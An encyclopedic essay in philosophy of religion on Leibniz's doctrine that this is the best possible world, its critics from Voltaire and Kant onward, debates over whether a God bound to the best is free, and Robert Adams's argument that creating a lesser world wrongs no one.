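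In *Candide* (1759), Voltaire has Dr. Pangloss teach the doctrine and apply it to one misfortune after another. When James the Anabaptist falls into Lisbon harbour, Candide wants to jump in after him. Pangloss stops Candide by arguing that the harbour was made on purpose for this Anabaptist to drown in. Leibniz never argued like this. He thought that every evil belongs to the best plan, but this does not imply that a harbour exists so that someone can drown in it.

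### Kant's change of mind

Immanuel Kant wrote about the earthquake in 1756 and blamed the continuing tremors on fire in underground vaults. Three years later he still defended optimism in *An Attempt at Some Reflections on Optimism* (1759), which begins with the thought that if God chooses, he chooses only what is best. Rodriguez-Pereyra explains in *Kant on the existence and uniqueness of the best possible world* that Kant wanted to establish that there is exactly one best world. Kant therefore opposed both those who thought that every world has a better one and those who, like Reinhard, thought that several might tie for best. *Kant and the Crusians in the Debate on Optimism* (2018) follows the quarrel into 1760, when Daniel Weymann, who held that the actual world is merely one of the good ones, was still attacking Kant in print.

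Kant later became dissatisfied with his essay and stopped using the word "optimism", but he gave up the doctrine slowly. In lectures of 1783–84, which Genazzano quotes, he still called it a "necessary maxim of our reason".

In September 1791 Kant published "On the Miscarriage of All Philosophical Trials in Theodicy". *Theodicy and Honesty* (Wood, 2026) describes theodicy in Kant's essay as a legal proceeding before the court of reason. Kant concluded that the philosophers defending God had failed. He called their theodicy "doctrinal" and contrasted it with "authentic" theodicy. *On Artistic and Moral Wisdom in the Theodicy* (Hare, 2026) explains authentic theodicy as God's declaration, through our practical reason, that there is a wisdom behind the world, though it is hidden from us.

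Kant's model was Job, the biblical sufferer whose friends insist that he must have deserved his misfortunes. Job refuses to claim knowledge about God that he lacks, even to defend God. In *Judging the Inner Judge*, Muchnik reads the essay as Kant's belated attempt to restrain his own earlier habits of thought. Kant still believed that God ordered the world wisely but no longer tried to prove it.

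### Did the earthquake end optimism?

Historians have often dated the end of optimism to the Lisbon earthquake. The publisher's description of Caro's *The best of all possible worlds?*, a survey of the doctrine's earlier critics, still dates it to 1 November 1755, the day the earthquake struck. Strickland calls this story a fiction that commentators have repeated until everyone believes it. He finds that optimism had lost most of its support by the mid-1740s, and that critics had made the main objections long before the earthquake.

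Some of these objections came from theologians who thought that Leibniz had forgotten the fall of Adam and Eve. In 1712 Georg Christian Knoerr and Johann Franz Budde argued that God made the best world, one without evil, and that human sin then spoiled it. In 1725 Christian Eberhard Weismann objected that a God whose nature requires him to choose the best is not free, and Castel repeated the objection in 1737.

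Others questioned whether this world could be the best. An author who called himself Du Pont-Bertris asked in 1726 why infinite goodness and power could not produce a world without evil. Castel thought sin so great an evil that no amount of perfection could outweigh it. In 1745 Christian August Crusius denied that there is a best world, because every world is finite and God could always add to its perfection. According to Bornholdt's *Rethinking Perfection* (2025), Crusius also argued that even if a best world existed, nobody could prove which one it was. In 1746 the Abbé Pluche complained that we have no other worlds to compare with ours.

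Of the critics after 1755 whom Strickland discusses, only Voltaire mentioned the earthquake in connection with optimism. Kant studied the earthquake and went on defending the doctrine, which also suggests that the earthquake had little to do with its decline. Philosophers and theologians clearly did not need an earthquake to turn against optimism. But Strickland's evidence comes mostly from books, reviews and dissertations. The earthquake may have had more influence on ordinary readers, more of whom probably read *Candide* than Crusius.

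### Does the world contain too much evil?

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist, thought a tour of hospitals, prisons, torture chambers and battlefields could cure the most hardened optimist. Voltaire's satire similarly confronts optimists with examples of suffering. Strickland (2010) argues in *False Optimism?* that anyone who says our world contains too much evil to be the best must know how much evil the best world may contain, and that ours contains more. In the same way, someone who says a creature has too many legs to be an arachnid must know how many legs an arachnid can have and how many this creature has.

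Nobody knows how much evil the best world would contain, or how much ours does. The critic cannot assume that the best world contains no evil, because Leibniz denies this. And our own world includes its whole future and any afterlife, so we have seen almost none of it. People disagree even about how much evil there is in life on earth. Bayle saw monuments to human misery everywhere, in prisons, hospitals, gallows and beggars. Leibniz answered that there are incomparably more houses than prisons. Strickland cautiously sides with Leibniz. He thinks earthly life contains "a fair amount" of evil, but no more evil than good, and that Leibniz's best world could contain as much. He admits he may be wrong, but doubts that anyone could easily show it.

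Strickland seems to ask for more than the critic needs, since a single better world would be enough to refute Leibniz. Similarly, we can show that a runner could have run a little faster without knowing her fastest possible time. Voltaire suggests a better world in which the disaster strikes a desert. In 1767 the Jesuit François Para du Phanjas suggested another, with the same laws and the same human race but without most of the evils.

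It is hard to show that a world with the earthquake elsewhere is possible and would be better as a whole. Moving an earthquake may require different laws of nature or a different history, as Franklin's examples of carpets and pianos suggest, and we cannot follow the consequences through an entire world.

Slater Simek reaches a similar conclusion in *Is This the Best Possible World?* (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, October 2025). He opposes the argument that God does not exist because a better world is possible. Most philosophers who reject this argument concede that God could have made a better world but deny that he had to. Simek argues that we should not concede that God could have done so, because we do not know whether a better world is possible.

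Scepticism of this kind protects Leibniz from refutation but doesn't support his doctrine. A critic who thinks the world would very probably have been better without the Lisbon earthquake still has evidence against optimism, though not proof. The dispute then depends on whether we know too little about the rest of the world to estimate that probability even roughly.

### Does the doctrine insult people who suffer?

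Voltaire thought it was an outrage to tell the victims of Lisbon that their deaths served the good of the world. He was partly attacking the view that evils are really goods, which Leibniz did not hold. Leibniz wrote that "a thing does not become pleasing just because it is necessary". Some people did not find Leibniz's doctrine cruel, including Queen Sophie Charlotte of Prussia, who thanked him for her peace of mind, and Rousseau, who was ill when he wrote to Voltaire.

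Rodriguez-Pereyra doubts that people who have just lived through an earthquake would take comfort from hearing either that this is the best possible world or that it isn't. He also doubts that the promise of a future life can make up for every loss. If a professional tennis player loses his arms, for example, eternal happiness for his soul will not give him back the life he had planned.

A true statement can be cruel to make at a bedside, so the charge of cruelty does not show that optimism is false. Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from Kant's essay on Job. *Kantian Antitheodicism and Job's Sincerity* presents the essay as a reason to reject theodicies on ethical as well as intellectual grounds. If that is right, a theodicy is objectionable in itself, even in a lecture hall with no victims present.

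### Does it make people passive?

Pangloss's speech at the harbour suggests that an optimist has no reason to prevent anything. Leibniz knew this argument and called it the lazy sophism. The mistake is to infer "it will happen whatever I do" from "whatever will happen is already settled". If the Anabaptist is going to survive, he may survive *because* Candide jumps in. Leibniz would have told Candide to jump. We do not know beforehand what God has decided, so Leibniz advises us to do what we think God would want, and to be content with the outcome only once it is past.

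The theologian John Hick complained that if this is the best possible world, there is no hope of improving it. But Leibniz uses "world" to mean a complete history, and the best history may be one in which life gets better. An optimist can expect doctors to cure a disease next century and can work to help find the cure.

If Candide were a consistent optimist, he would still face a difficulty. He would know before he moved that whatever he did would belong to the best possible world. He could not jump to keep the world from being worse than it might have been, since he would believe that was impossible. He would need another reason, such as concern for the drowning man or a wish to do what God would want. Leibniz can supply such reasons, but they do not come from his claim that this world is the best.

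## Whether a creator bound to the best is free

Weismann and Castel objected to Leibniz that a God whose nature requires him to choose the best is not free. Believers have usually held that God created freely, meaning that he could have made a different world or none at all. Many also think that God deserves thanks for creating only if he did it freely.

William Rowe sets out the difficulty in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on divine freedom. Suppose God has only three options: make a world containing only dead matter swirling in a void, make a world where conscious creatures lead good and happy lives, or make nothing. The second is clearly the best. If God's perfect goodness guarantees that he will choose it, he could not have done anything else, and it is hard to see how he chose freely. If his goodness does not guarantee this, he might have done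 worse, and then he would have been less than perfectly good.

A person can be good and still be able to do worse. A generous woman could have been mean yesterday, and that would only have made her a slightly worse person. But on the traditional view God is perfectly good by nature, and he can no more stop being so than the number two can stop being even. A few philosophers reject this part of the traditional view, though most believers think that gives up too much. Theodore Guleserian argues that God might have failed to be perfectly good, and that a being who could have failed is superior to one who could not.

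The problem is most serious if exactly one world is best, since a creator could at least choose among several worlds that tied for best.

### Leibniz: inclined but not necessitated

In 1715 and 1716 Leibniz exchanged letters with Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher and clergyman, who published them in 1717 after Leibniz's death. Both men believed that God necessarily exists, is necessarily perfect and always does what is best. They disagreed about how God's reasons lead to his choices.

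Leibniz distinguishes two kinds of necessity. Something is metaphysically (or absolutely) necessary if its opposite contains a contradiction, as a four-sided triangle does. Something is morally necessary if a perfectly wise and good being would be certain to choose it. In his fifth letter, Leibniz says it is a muddle to claim that whatever God does not choose is impossible. In the story of the pyramid, for example, the world where Sextus buys a garden and dies old contains no contradiction, so it is possible in itself. It fails to exist only because God prefers a better one. Leibniz concludes that motives "incline without necessitating", meaning that God's choice is certain even though its opposite is not a contradiction.

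Clarke complained that Leibniz made everything a matter of fate. Leibniz replied in his third letter to Clarke that we should fear only a blind fate, one without wisdom or choice. He agreed with the Stoics that passion takes away our freedom because it stops us from deliberating properly. Since God has no passions, Leibniz thought him the only perfectly free being.

Rowe argues that the distinction between the two kinds of necessity does not preserve God's freedom. Leibniz infers that God chooses the best world from the premises that a perfect God would choose it and that a perfect God exists. Leibniz has to deny that this conclusion is absolutely necessary. But he says that anyone who does less good than they could lacks wisdom or goodness, which makes the first premise absolutely necessary. He thinks the second is absolutely necessary too, because God could not have failed to exist or to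 be perfect. Whatever follows logically from absolutely necessary premises is also absolutely necessary, though Rowe notes that Leibniz toyed early on with denying this rule.

Leibniz's distinction works for a person, whose motives may make a choice certain without making it absolutely necessary, because the person might have had other motives. Similarly, if John is a bachelor, he must be unmarried, but he could have been married because he didn't have to be a bachelor. God, however, could not have had other motives. Leibniz also did not think that "inclining" leaves a choice open. Robert Adams (2004) reports that Leibniz told Clarke that every mind follows its strongest inclination by a moral necessity.

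Rowe's argument does not refute Leibniz's claim that the lesser worlds are possible in themselves. But that claim does not show that God could have created them. A recipe for a poisoned cake contains no contradiction, but it would not give the cook an alternative if it were absolutely impossible for her to follow it.

### Clarke: reasons that do not cause

Leibniz had compared a person making a choice to a pair of scales, which stay still unless one side is heavier. Clarke rejects the comparison in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*. Scales are entirely passive, he argues, whereas a mind that considers its motives also acts, and he calls acting "the essence of Liberty". In his view, reasons give the agent an occasion to choose, but the agent causes the choice.

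Clarke applies this to God by separating judgment from choice. God cannot help seeing which course is best, but choosing it is a separate act, and he has the power not to perform it. If God promises not to destroy the world on a certain day, he will certainly keep his promise, but he has as much physical power to destroy the world on that day as on any other.

Rowe replies to Clarke that the question is whether God could *choose* to break his promise, not whether he has the strength to destroy the world, which nobody doubts. A being that chose to break a solemn promise would not be perfectly good, and Clarke agrees that God is necessarily perfectly good. It is therefore logically impossible for God to make this choice, and Rowe thinks nobody has the power to make a choice that is logically impossible for them. The same applies to choosing a lesser world, since Clarke says that God "cannot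 but do always what is best and wisest in the whole".

Clarke replied that God's inability to will something contrary to his goodness is no lack of liberty, just as his inability to do something contradictory is no lack of power. Rowe grants the point about power. But Clarke defined liberty as the power to choose otherwise, so if God lacks this power, for whatever reason, he lacks liberty by Clarke's own definition, just as he does not freely refrain from making square circles.

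One might defend Clarke by saying that God has a power he would never use. The philosopher Nelson Pike held a similar view, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains. He thought that God is able to act wrongly but has a character so firm that we can be completely sure he won't. A kind person is able to kick a dog in this sense. However, there may be some possible world in which the kind person does kick the dog. If God is good in every possible world, he doesn't use his ability in any of them, and it is hard to see how the ability gives him a real alternative.

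Rowe's case against Clarke is stronger than his case against Leibniz because it relies on Clarke's own definition of freedom. Leibniz, unlike Clarke, could admit that God's choice is absolutely necessary and still call it free, if freedom does not require alternatives.

### Four conditions for a free choice

Philosophers have proposed four main conditions for divine freedom. Each has a different implication if one world is best and God's goodness guarantees that he will make it.

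1. *Alternatives at the time of action.* An agent acts freely only if, in that very situation, it could have done something else. By this condition, God does not freely make the best world.
2. *No external constraint.* A prisoner is not free to leave because walls and chains prevent it. Nothing outside God makes him create, so he meets this condition.
3. *Responsiveness to reasons.* A free agent recognizes the reasons for and against an action, weighs them correctly and acts accordingly. God does this perfectly when he makes the best world because it is best.
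4. *Being the ultimate source.* A free action begins with the agent, and not with something else that made the agent act. Nothing made God or caused him to act, so he meets this condition too.

Freedom seems to require more than the absence of external constraint. Someone with an irresistible impulse may face no outside obstacle and still not be free. Defenders of God's freedom therefore usually add that God acts on reasons, or that his actions begin with him.

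Some believers have a special motive for insisting that freedom requires alternatives. They explain much of the world's evil by saying God gave people the freedom to do wrong. If people could be free without alternatives, God could have made them so that they always freely did right. It would be awkward for them to say that human freedom requires alternatives but God's does not. Even so, most recent writers on divine freedom deny that it always requires alternatives.

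Senor, in *Defending Divine Freedom*, tries to remove the awkwardness by asking why we want humans to have alternatives. He finds three worries: events before our birth may have settled what we do, another person may be manipulating us, or an addiction or disorder may be driving us. None of these applies to God. God lacks only the ability to act against what he sees as the best reasons, and Senor doubts that freedom requires being able to act irrationally. O'Connor, in *Can God Be Free?*, a review of Rowe's book of the same name, agrees that God and humans differ here, because created beings need alternatives to be the ultimate origin of their choices and a God who depends on nothing does not.

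Talbott (2009), in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency*, goes further and argues that even humans can act freely without alternatives. A mother who loves her baby may find it unthinkable to abandon it, yet she looks after it freely. Rowe had given the opposing example of a child who gets an electric shock every time he fails to say "Yes sir!" to his teacher. Eventually the child cannot say anything else, and he does not say it freely. Talbott agrees, but points out that the child responds automatically, whereas the mother acts on her own reasonable judgment about what is best. An alcoholic who decides to refuse a drink and can't is unfree because he cannot follow his judgment, while the mother can follow hers and is only unable to act against it.

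Rowe explains cases like the mother's by appealing to the person's earlier free choices. A man may be unable to torture his wife because he once freely decided to spend his life with her and came to love her. He then deserves some credit for this inability, although he isn't now free to do otherwise. Talbott answers that the mother may never have chosen her maternal feelings. If Rowe is right, though, his explanation doesn't apply to God, because there was never a time before God's character was perfect when he could have formed it.

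### Bonnie Chance

Wes Morriston designed an example to show that a being can be its own source, act on good reasons and still not be free. Bonnie Chance is a finite person who comes into existence by chance, without any cause. Her nature prevents her from choosing what she considers less than the best. Morriston says that Bonnie does not act freely when she does good, because her nature is responsible for it and she is "stuck" with that nature. He thinks the same is true of God. Morriston uses Bonnie only to test what we mean by freedom, so it doesn't matter to him whether such a person could exist.

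Talbott replies first that "nature" has two meanings. It can mean an essence, the set of properties a thing could not exist without. An essence is an abstract object, like a number, so it cannot make anyone do anything. "Nature" can also mean someone's actual character, which does influence what they do, as when honesty keeps a man from lying. Bonnie might have had a different character, so we can distinguish her from the character she happens to have. We can't distinguish God from his goodness in this way, because he could not have been anything but good, so there is no separate God for his goodness to constrain.

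Talbott's second reply is that Bonnie is free after all. If we set aside all her traits, desires and attitudes, no particular person remains who could act, freely or not. If we instead think of Bonnie as a rational person with sound judgment, her actions come from her own reasoning, and chance explains only why she exists.

The first reply counters the idea that God's nature forces him to act, as if it were something separate from him. But Morriston can drop that idea and say only that neither Bonnie nor God chose what they would value. Talbott answers that no one freely chooses to become a free agent, since human beings do not choose the desires and powers of judgment they start life with. Morriston could respond that humans can at least sometimes act against the character they started with, whereas Bonnie never can. This response again assumes that a free agent must be able to act otherwise,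 so the example of Bonnie will mostly persuade people who already accept that requirement.

The philosopher Thomas Morris proposed that God has some control over his nature because he causes it. Critics object that God would already need the power to cause things before he could give himself that power. Rowe adds that even if the idea makes sense, God could not have given himself any other nature, so he would have no more choice about doing what is best than a leaf has about moving when the wind blows.

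### Modal collapse

If God must make the best world, it may follow that no other world is possible. Philosophers call this result modal collapse, since "modal" refers to possibility and necessity. Kraay explains how it comes about in *Theism and Modal Collapse* (2011).

1. God exists and is perfectly good, wise and powerful in every possible world.
2. Whichever world is actual, God permits it to be actual.
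3. A perfect being would not permit a worse world to be actual when a better one was available.
4. One world is better than all the others.
5. So none of the others could be actual.
6. But a world that could not be actual is not a possible world. So the best world is the only possible one.

On the view that only the best world is possible, someone who drank coffee this morning could not have drunk tea. That world would also be best only in a trivial sense, because there would be no other possible world to compare it with. If several worlds tied for best, all of them would be possible, but no others would be.

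The argument assumes that God alone determines which world becomes actual. If free creatures or random events partly determine this, a worse world may result even though God did his part perfectly. Talbott relies on a similar point. Even if God necessarily creates the people he does, their lives could still go differently if he also necessarily leaves some things to chance. Leibniz can't say this, because his God chooses a complete history. He would have to fall back on his claim that the other worlds are possible in themselves.

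In 1983 Guleserian argued against the traditional God on the grounds that God's perfection conflicts with our beliefs about what is possible. His argument does not assume that there is a best world. If God exists in every possible world, he exists in the terrible ones and permits them. But a perfect being would not permit them, so either terrible worlds are impossible or there is no such God. Guleserian thinks terrible worlds are clearly possible. He describes one in which the only creatures with feelings are animals that suffer long bouts of agony and spend the few hours in between barely keeping themselves alive. Since these animals make no moral choices, nobody can justify their suffering by saying that freedom requires it or that it builds character.

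Tidman (1993), in *The Epistemology of Evil Possibilities*, replies that being able to conceive of such a world does not show that it is possible, because possibility, unlike conceivability, does not depend on our minds. Many philosophers think, for instance, that gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, though nothing in the meaning of the word "gold" rules it out. We can also conceive of a perfect God who exists necessarily, and if there is one, terrible worlds are impossible. Tidman concludes that the critic can at best reach a stand-off between conflicting intuitions.

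Kraay takes Tidman to mean that each side may then keep its own belief, and objects that two equally competent people should both suspend judgment if they agree that intuition supports both claims equally and that no argument settles the matter. That seems right, and if so, the believer would have to give up the belief even though the critic has not won. Tidman's reply is also less convincing as a defence of total collapse. We may reasonably doubt that a world containing only tormented animals is possible, but it is much harder to doubt that a leaf could have fallen a minute later than it did.

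### Thanks and praise

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, concludes that if there is a best world, God necessarily creates it and we have no basis for thanking or praising him for it. We are often especially grateful to people who do more for us than duty requires, partly because they could have done only their duty. In Rowe's view, God could not have made a lesser world instead, even if Robert Adams is right that God had no duty to make the best one.

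Senor distinguishes praise from thanks. Believers praise God for who he is and thank him for what he has done. A being that is the source of everything and is by nature loving, just and merciful seems worthy of praise whether or not it could have acted differently. We praise a hero for what she did, such as risking her life to save a child, but Senor thinks worship is a different kind of praise.

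Senor argues that thanks does not require freedom either. He describes an aunt who often sends generous presents and, because of her upbringing, strong religious convictions and belief in giving to family, cannot really resist sending them. Her nephew or niece would still have a duty to thank her. Senor thinks we owe thanks to people who benefit us out of concern for our welfare. He suggests that even this condition may be too strict, since a selfish uncle who gives a present mainly for the tax deduction also deserves thanks, provided he could see that it would do the recipient good.

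The aunt is a convincing counterexample to the claim that thanks are appropriate only if the giver could have refused. We may even be more touched by a present from someone who could not bear to let us go without. Rowe could reply that the aunt might have grown up to be less generous, whereas God could not have been different. But it would be odd to wait to thank her until we knew whether she could have turned out differently.

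Senor's examples also suggest that the giver's motive affects what kind of thanks is fitting. The aunt sends presents because she cares about the recipient, while the uncle sends them mainly for tax reasons. Leibniz's God wishes every creature well, but he chooses a world for its value as a whole. Someone who exists because the best whole happens to include them may wonder whether their life is more like the aunt's present or the uncle's. If they want to thank God for it, they may care less about whether he could have refused than about whether he made the world partly for their sake.

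## Robert Adams's argument that a lesser world wrongs no one

In *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), Adams claims that God could make a world that is less than the best and still be perfectly good. He sees no good reason to believe that there is a best possible world, but he assumes for the sake of argument that there is. He observes that religious people usually thank God for their lives as an "undeserved personal favor" rather than praise his good judgment in creating them, and that many of them suppose he could have made more excellent creatures. Adams thinks that people with this attitude can reject the principle, which he labels (P), that a perfectly good agent who creates any world must create the best one it can.

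Whether (P) is true depends on what perfect goodness requires. Act utilitarians must accept (P), because they hold that everyone is morally obliged to bring about the best state of affairs they can. Adams finds a similar view in Leibniz, who held that people should follow general rules because they cannot foresee most consequences, whereas God should simply produce the best result. Adams argues only that (P) is not part of the ethics typical of Judaism and Christianity, so Jews and Christians can consistently reject it. He does not try to refute utilitarianism.

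Adams thinks that someone who is not a utilitarian could have only two reasons for accepting (P). One is that a creator who made a lesser world would wrong someone or be unkind to them. The other is that the choice would reveal a defect in the creator's character, even if nobody had grounds for complaint.

### Who could complain about a lesser world?

If God made everything other than himself, the only beings he could have wronged are his own creatures. Adams holds that God does not wrong the creatures of the best world by leaving them out, because they never exist, and nobody can wrong or be unkind to someone who never exists. We do speak of obligations to future generations, who do not exist yet. Adams explains that these people may come to exist, and that if they do, we will have wronged them by acting in certain ways now. It does not follow that we owe it to them to bring them into existence.

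That leaves the creatures of the lesser world. Adams thinks it plausible that God could make a lesser world with three characteristics:

(1) None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world.

(2) None of them has a life so miserable that it would have been better for that creature never to have existed.

(3) Each of them is at least as happy overall as it would have been in any other world where it could have existed.

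Grover (2003), in *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*, calls any world with characteristics (2) and (3) an "Adams world". He criticizes much of what Adams does with the idea but agrees that no creature in such a world has a complaint against God on its own behalf.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best possible world contains Ann and Ben, each with a happiness of 90, and that any life above 0 is worth living. God instead makes a world with Cora and Dan, each with 60. Neither of them would exist in the best world. If no other world would give either of them more than 60, God has done as well for each of them as he could. Ann and Ben have lost nothing, because they never exist.

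Adams also asks what would follow if no lesser world had characteristic (3). Suppose a third world would give Cora 70 and Dan only 40. If Cora complains that God should have made that one, she is asking for special treatment at Dan's expense. She might appeal instead to a general rule against making any world in which some creature is less happy than it could have been. But on the present assumption only the best world obeys that rule, and Cora does not exist there. She cannot have lost anything when God ignored the rule, since following it would have prevented her existence.

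Cora could state a narrower rule, that God should not make a world if he could make another with the same creatures in which one is happier and none is less happy. If some world would give her 70 and leave Dan with 60, a God who followed this rule would have made it, and she would have gained. Adams's reply does not answer that complaint, but it doesn't need to, because a God who followed the narrower rule could still give Cora and Dan a world that falls short of the best.

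Adams finds it harder to say whether God would be unkind to a creature he could have made happier. If kindness is a tendency to promote someone's happiness, God would be less than perfectly kind to that creature. But many believers accept that God may limit a person's happiness as a punishment, or to avoid interfering with someone else's freedom. Adams suggests that God might also do so because he wants to create and love a certain group of creatures, as long as all of them have satisfying lives.

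### A child who could not have existed otherwise

An act can seem to wrong someone even though that person has a life worth living and would never have existed without the act. Philosophers now call this the non-identity problem. Adams presents it as an objection to his argument in what he calls Case (A).

A couple want to raise a child with a severe intellectual disability but cannot adopt one. Before conceiving, they take a drug that they know will alter the genes and chromosomes in their reproductive cells, and they have a child with such a disability. They love the child, help it develop as far as it can, and have enough money that nobody else will ever have to support it. The child is happy on the whole, though many intellectual and social pleasures are beyond it.

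Adams agrees with his critics that the couple did something wrong, but he denies that they wronged the child. In his view, a creator does not wrong a creature by creating it if two conditions hold:

(4) The creature is not so miserable that it would have been better off never existing.

(5) Nobody who came into existence in better or happier circumstances would have been that same creature.

The child in Case (A) meets both conditions. A child conceived without the drug would have had different genes and would have been somebody else. Adams suspects that we confuse the case with injury during pregnancy, where it is more reasonable to say that the parents harmed a child who would have been born anyway. He also thinks that the parents may rightly feel guilty and that the child becomes the focus of their guilt.

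Condition (5) depends on what makes someone the person they are. Michael Levine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls Adams's criterion of identity "both stipulative and counterintuitive". Vince Vitale defends Adams but takes this kind of objection seriously. In *Non-Identity Theodicy* (2020), he describes a view popular among believers that a person is an immaterial soul that God could join to any body, in any universe. On that view, God could have put Cora's soul into the best world and given her a happiness of 90, so hardly any lesser world would have characteristic (3).

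Not everyone who believes in souls accepts this. Some think that a child's soul comes from the souls of its parents, or that each soul belongs to one particular body. Vitale also argues against the view that someone is the same person whenever the same particles come together in the same arrangement. If a being could produce Socrates by waving either arm, then waving both would produce two exactly similar people, who cannot both be Socrates. This is a good reason to doubt that matter and arrangement are enough to make someone Socrates, but it doesn't count against the view that Socrates is a soul. Adams's argument therefore works best for people who think that their parents and genes are part of what makes them who they are.

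### Jones and his son

In *Must God Create The Best?*, which shares its title with Adams's essay, Basinger argues that God could wrong people even if their lives are worth living. He imagines a man named Jones whose son could become a doctor and have a very satisfying life. Jones wants him in the family business, where his life would be satisfying, but less so. The son will do whatever his father wants. Basinger thinks that if Jones brings him into the business mainly for Jones's own benefit, he wrongs his son, however content the son later is. The principle is that when we control someone's life, we should not knowingly make it worse mainly to satisfy our own desires.

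Basinger applies this to the writer Helen Keller, whom a fever left deaf and blind at 19 months. In later work, Adams argued that the adult Keller had no reason to wish she had never been disabled, because her life was worth living and nearly everything she cared about in it had developed around her deafness and blindness. Basinger answers that God would still have wronged the healthy 19-month-old if he allowed the fever mainly to satisfy his own desires.

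Jones's son already exists when his father steers him into the business, and Keller already existed when she fell ill. Each could have had a better life. Nobody in a world with characteristic (3) could have had a better life, so Basinger's principle cannot show that God wrongs anyone by choosing such a world. The principle is a stronger objection to what Adams says about evils that people suffer during their lives. It also threatens his suggestion that God may make some creatures less happy because he wants to create and love a certain group. Vitale usefully distinguishes a God who created people to satisfy his own wish for company, who would be like Jones, from a God who created them so that there would be others for him to love, who would be acting for their good.

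Basinger also points out that God can rely on Adams's argument only if he knows that each creature's life will be worth living. God might know this if he had middle knowledge, which is knowledge of what every possible free creature would do in every situation, but Adams denies that God has it. Basinger allows that God could instead make sure, after creatures die, that every life turns out to be worth having.

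### Is our world an Adams world?

Adams claims only that God *could* make a lesser world without wronging anyone. Believers can use his argument to defend God's actual choice only if our world is such a world, and Grover doubts that it is.

He thinks our world probably has characteristic (3), because people could not easily have existed in a very different world. His mother's parents would almost certainly not have met without the First World War. His own parents would very probably not have met and married if his father's father had not died young. An almighty God might have arranged for the same people to exist without the war. But following a later essay by Adams, Grover says that people reasonably care about their own projects, friendships and history, not just about being the same individuals. A better but utterly different life might not matter to them as their own.

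It is much harder to believe that our world has characteristic (2). Some creatures live short lives so full of pain that existence seems only a burden to them. A believer can answer that life after death will make these lives worthwhile, but Grover sees a tension in that answer. If a painless life in another world would be too different for me to care about as mine, a painless life in heaven may be too different as well. But if I can reasonably look forward to heaven, I can also reasonably complain that God did not give me something more like it from the start.

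Grover admits that this tension can be relieved. Some theologians, for example, see the next life as a development of this one and not just as compensation for it. But a believer who uses such an explanation already has a theodicy, an account of why God permits evil, and that theodicy provides most of the explanation. Grover also notes that an Adams world may be very dull, because a lifeless world, with nobody in it to complain, automatically counts as one.

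Grover concludes that if some creatures have lives not worth living, only the fact that this is the best possible world could reconcile them to God. It is not obvious that this fact would, since a creature whose whole life is a burden might reasonably ask why the world's value should matter more than its own misery. Leibniz had no good answer.

### Goldfish and superhuman children

If the couple in Case (A) did not wrong their child, Adams has to explain what they did wrong. A critic might say that they broke the following principle:

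(Q) It is wrong knowingly to bring a being into existence when one could have brought a more excellent being into existence.

If (Q) is true, a perfectly good creator would not make less than the best, so (P) is true too. Adams rejects (Q) because of two further cases. In Case (B), a man breeds goldfish when he could have bred dogs or pigs, which are more intelligent and capable of greater satisfactions. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. In Case (C), a drug taken before conception would give a couple a child with vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. Adams thinks that parents who chose to have an ordinary child would do nothing wrong and need not have a character flaw. He expects some readers to disagree, but he doesn't expect the near-universal disapproval that Case (A) produces.

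He thinks our disapproval in Case (A) comes from a narrower principle:

(R) It is wrong for human beings to knowingly and voluntarily have a child whose mental or physical capacities are notably below the normal human range.

Adams gives (R) a religious basis to explain why he accepts it but rejects (Q). The choice might otherwise seem arbitrary, since both principles prohibit creating lesser beings. In his view, God has purposes for human life, and human beings, who belong to God, have a duty to respect those purposes. We should alter our children's genes only in ways that seem likely to help them share more fully in those purposes. This duty does not bind God, who might create many other kinds of beings without doing wrong.

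A reader who does not believe in God needs some other basis for (R), or may doubt that the couple did anything wrong, in which case the objection disappears. Gale (1998), in *R. M. Adams’s Theodicy of Grace*, suggests a simpler difference between God and the couple. An almighty God can guarantee that his creatures will have worthwhile lives, while human parents can only hope that their child will. But Gale also reports a version of the case from Donald Turner, in which parents deliberately conceive a child with a bad moral character when they could have had a better one, and admits that this analogy is harder to set aside. Such a child may hurt people who did not owe their existence to the parents' choice.

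The goldfish breeder is a good counterexample to (Q) but may not help Adams much with (P). We don't blame the breeder, but we don't think he is perfectly good either. His hobby also matters much less than the choice of a world. Adams himself remarks that a qualification such as "other things being equal" would hardly excuse someone deciding something so important.

### Grace

Even if nobody has a complaint, a good creator may have to be generous and free from envy, like the maker in Plato's *Timaeus*. Adams replies that Jews and Christians, unlike Plato, count grace as a virtue, by which he means a readiness to love people whether or not they deserve it. A gracious person appreciates the good in someone without asking whether somebody else has more. The psalmist in Psalm 8 is surprised that God cares for human beings at all. Adams finds this surprise hard to reconcile with the idea that God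 had to create us to bring about the best state of affairs.

A gracious God might create the best possible creatures, as long as their excellence was not his reason for choosing them. Grace is therefore not a preference for imperfect things, and it cannot explain why God would choose a lesser world. If Adams is right, the appeal to grace shows only that God could choose one without having a defect.

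Grover objects that grace is an attitude toward persons, and worlds are not persons. The best possible world need not contain the best possible creatures, and Leibniz denied that there is a best possible creature. So proving that God may love lesser creatures does not prove that he may choose a lesser world. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but a believer could reply that God might first decide whom to create and accept the world in which those people can exist, rather than first choose a world and then love whoever is in it.

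Basinger raises a different objection, that God's equal love for all his creatures does not entitle him to treat some of them less well than he could. Good parents love a disabled child as much as any other, but they also do everything they can to help that child flourish. The objection is a fair warning against using grace to excuse neglect, but it does not apply to a world with characteristic (3), because each creature there is already as happy as God could have made it.

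Gale asks whether God can be gracious to people who do not exist yet. He considers a broad use of Adams's idea, on which grace would excuse God for creating people who do wrong, though he allows that Adams may not have intended it. Gale thinks the relevant grace is the kind God shows to sinners, who have already proved that they do not deserve it. But people God has not yet created have done nothing good or bad, so to be gracious to them in this sense, God would need middle knowledge of what they are going to do.

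Gale then argues that God cannot knowingly create people who will turn out to be undeserving. Without middle knowledge, God cannot know that they will be undeserving. If he has middle knowledge, Gale argues, they would not be free, so they could not be undeserving. Gale compares God to someone who presses a button on a machine in which a random process, such as the decay of an atom, determines whether a gun fires. A passer-by who presses the button without knowing what will happen is not responsible for the resulting death. But someone who knows that the gun will fire this time, and presses the button for that reason, has caused the death. Gale thinks that a God who knew what each creature would do would likewise cause what it did.

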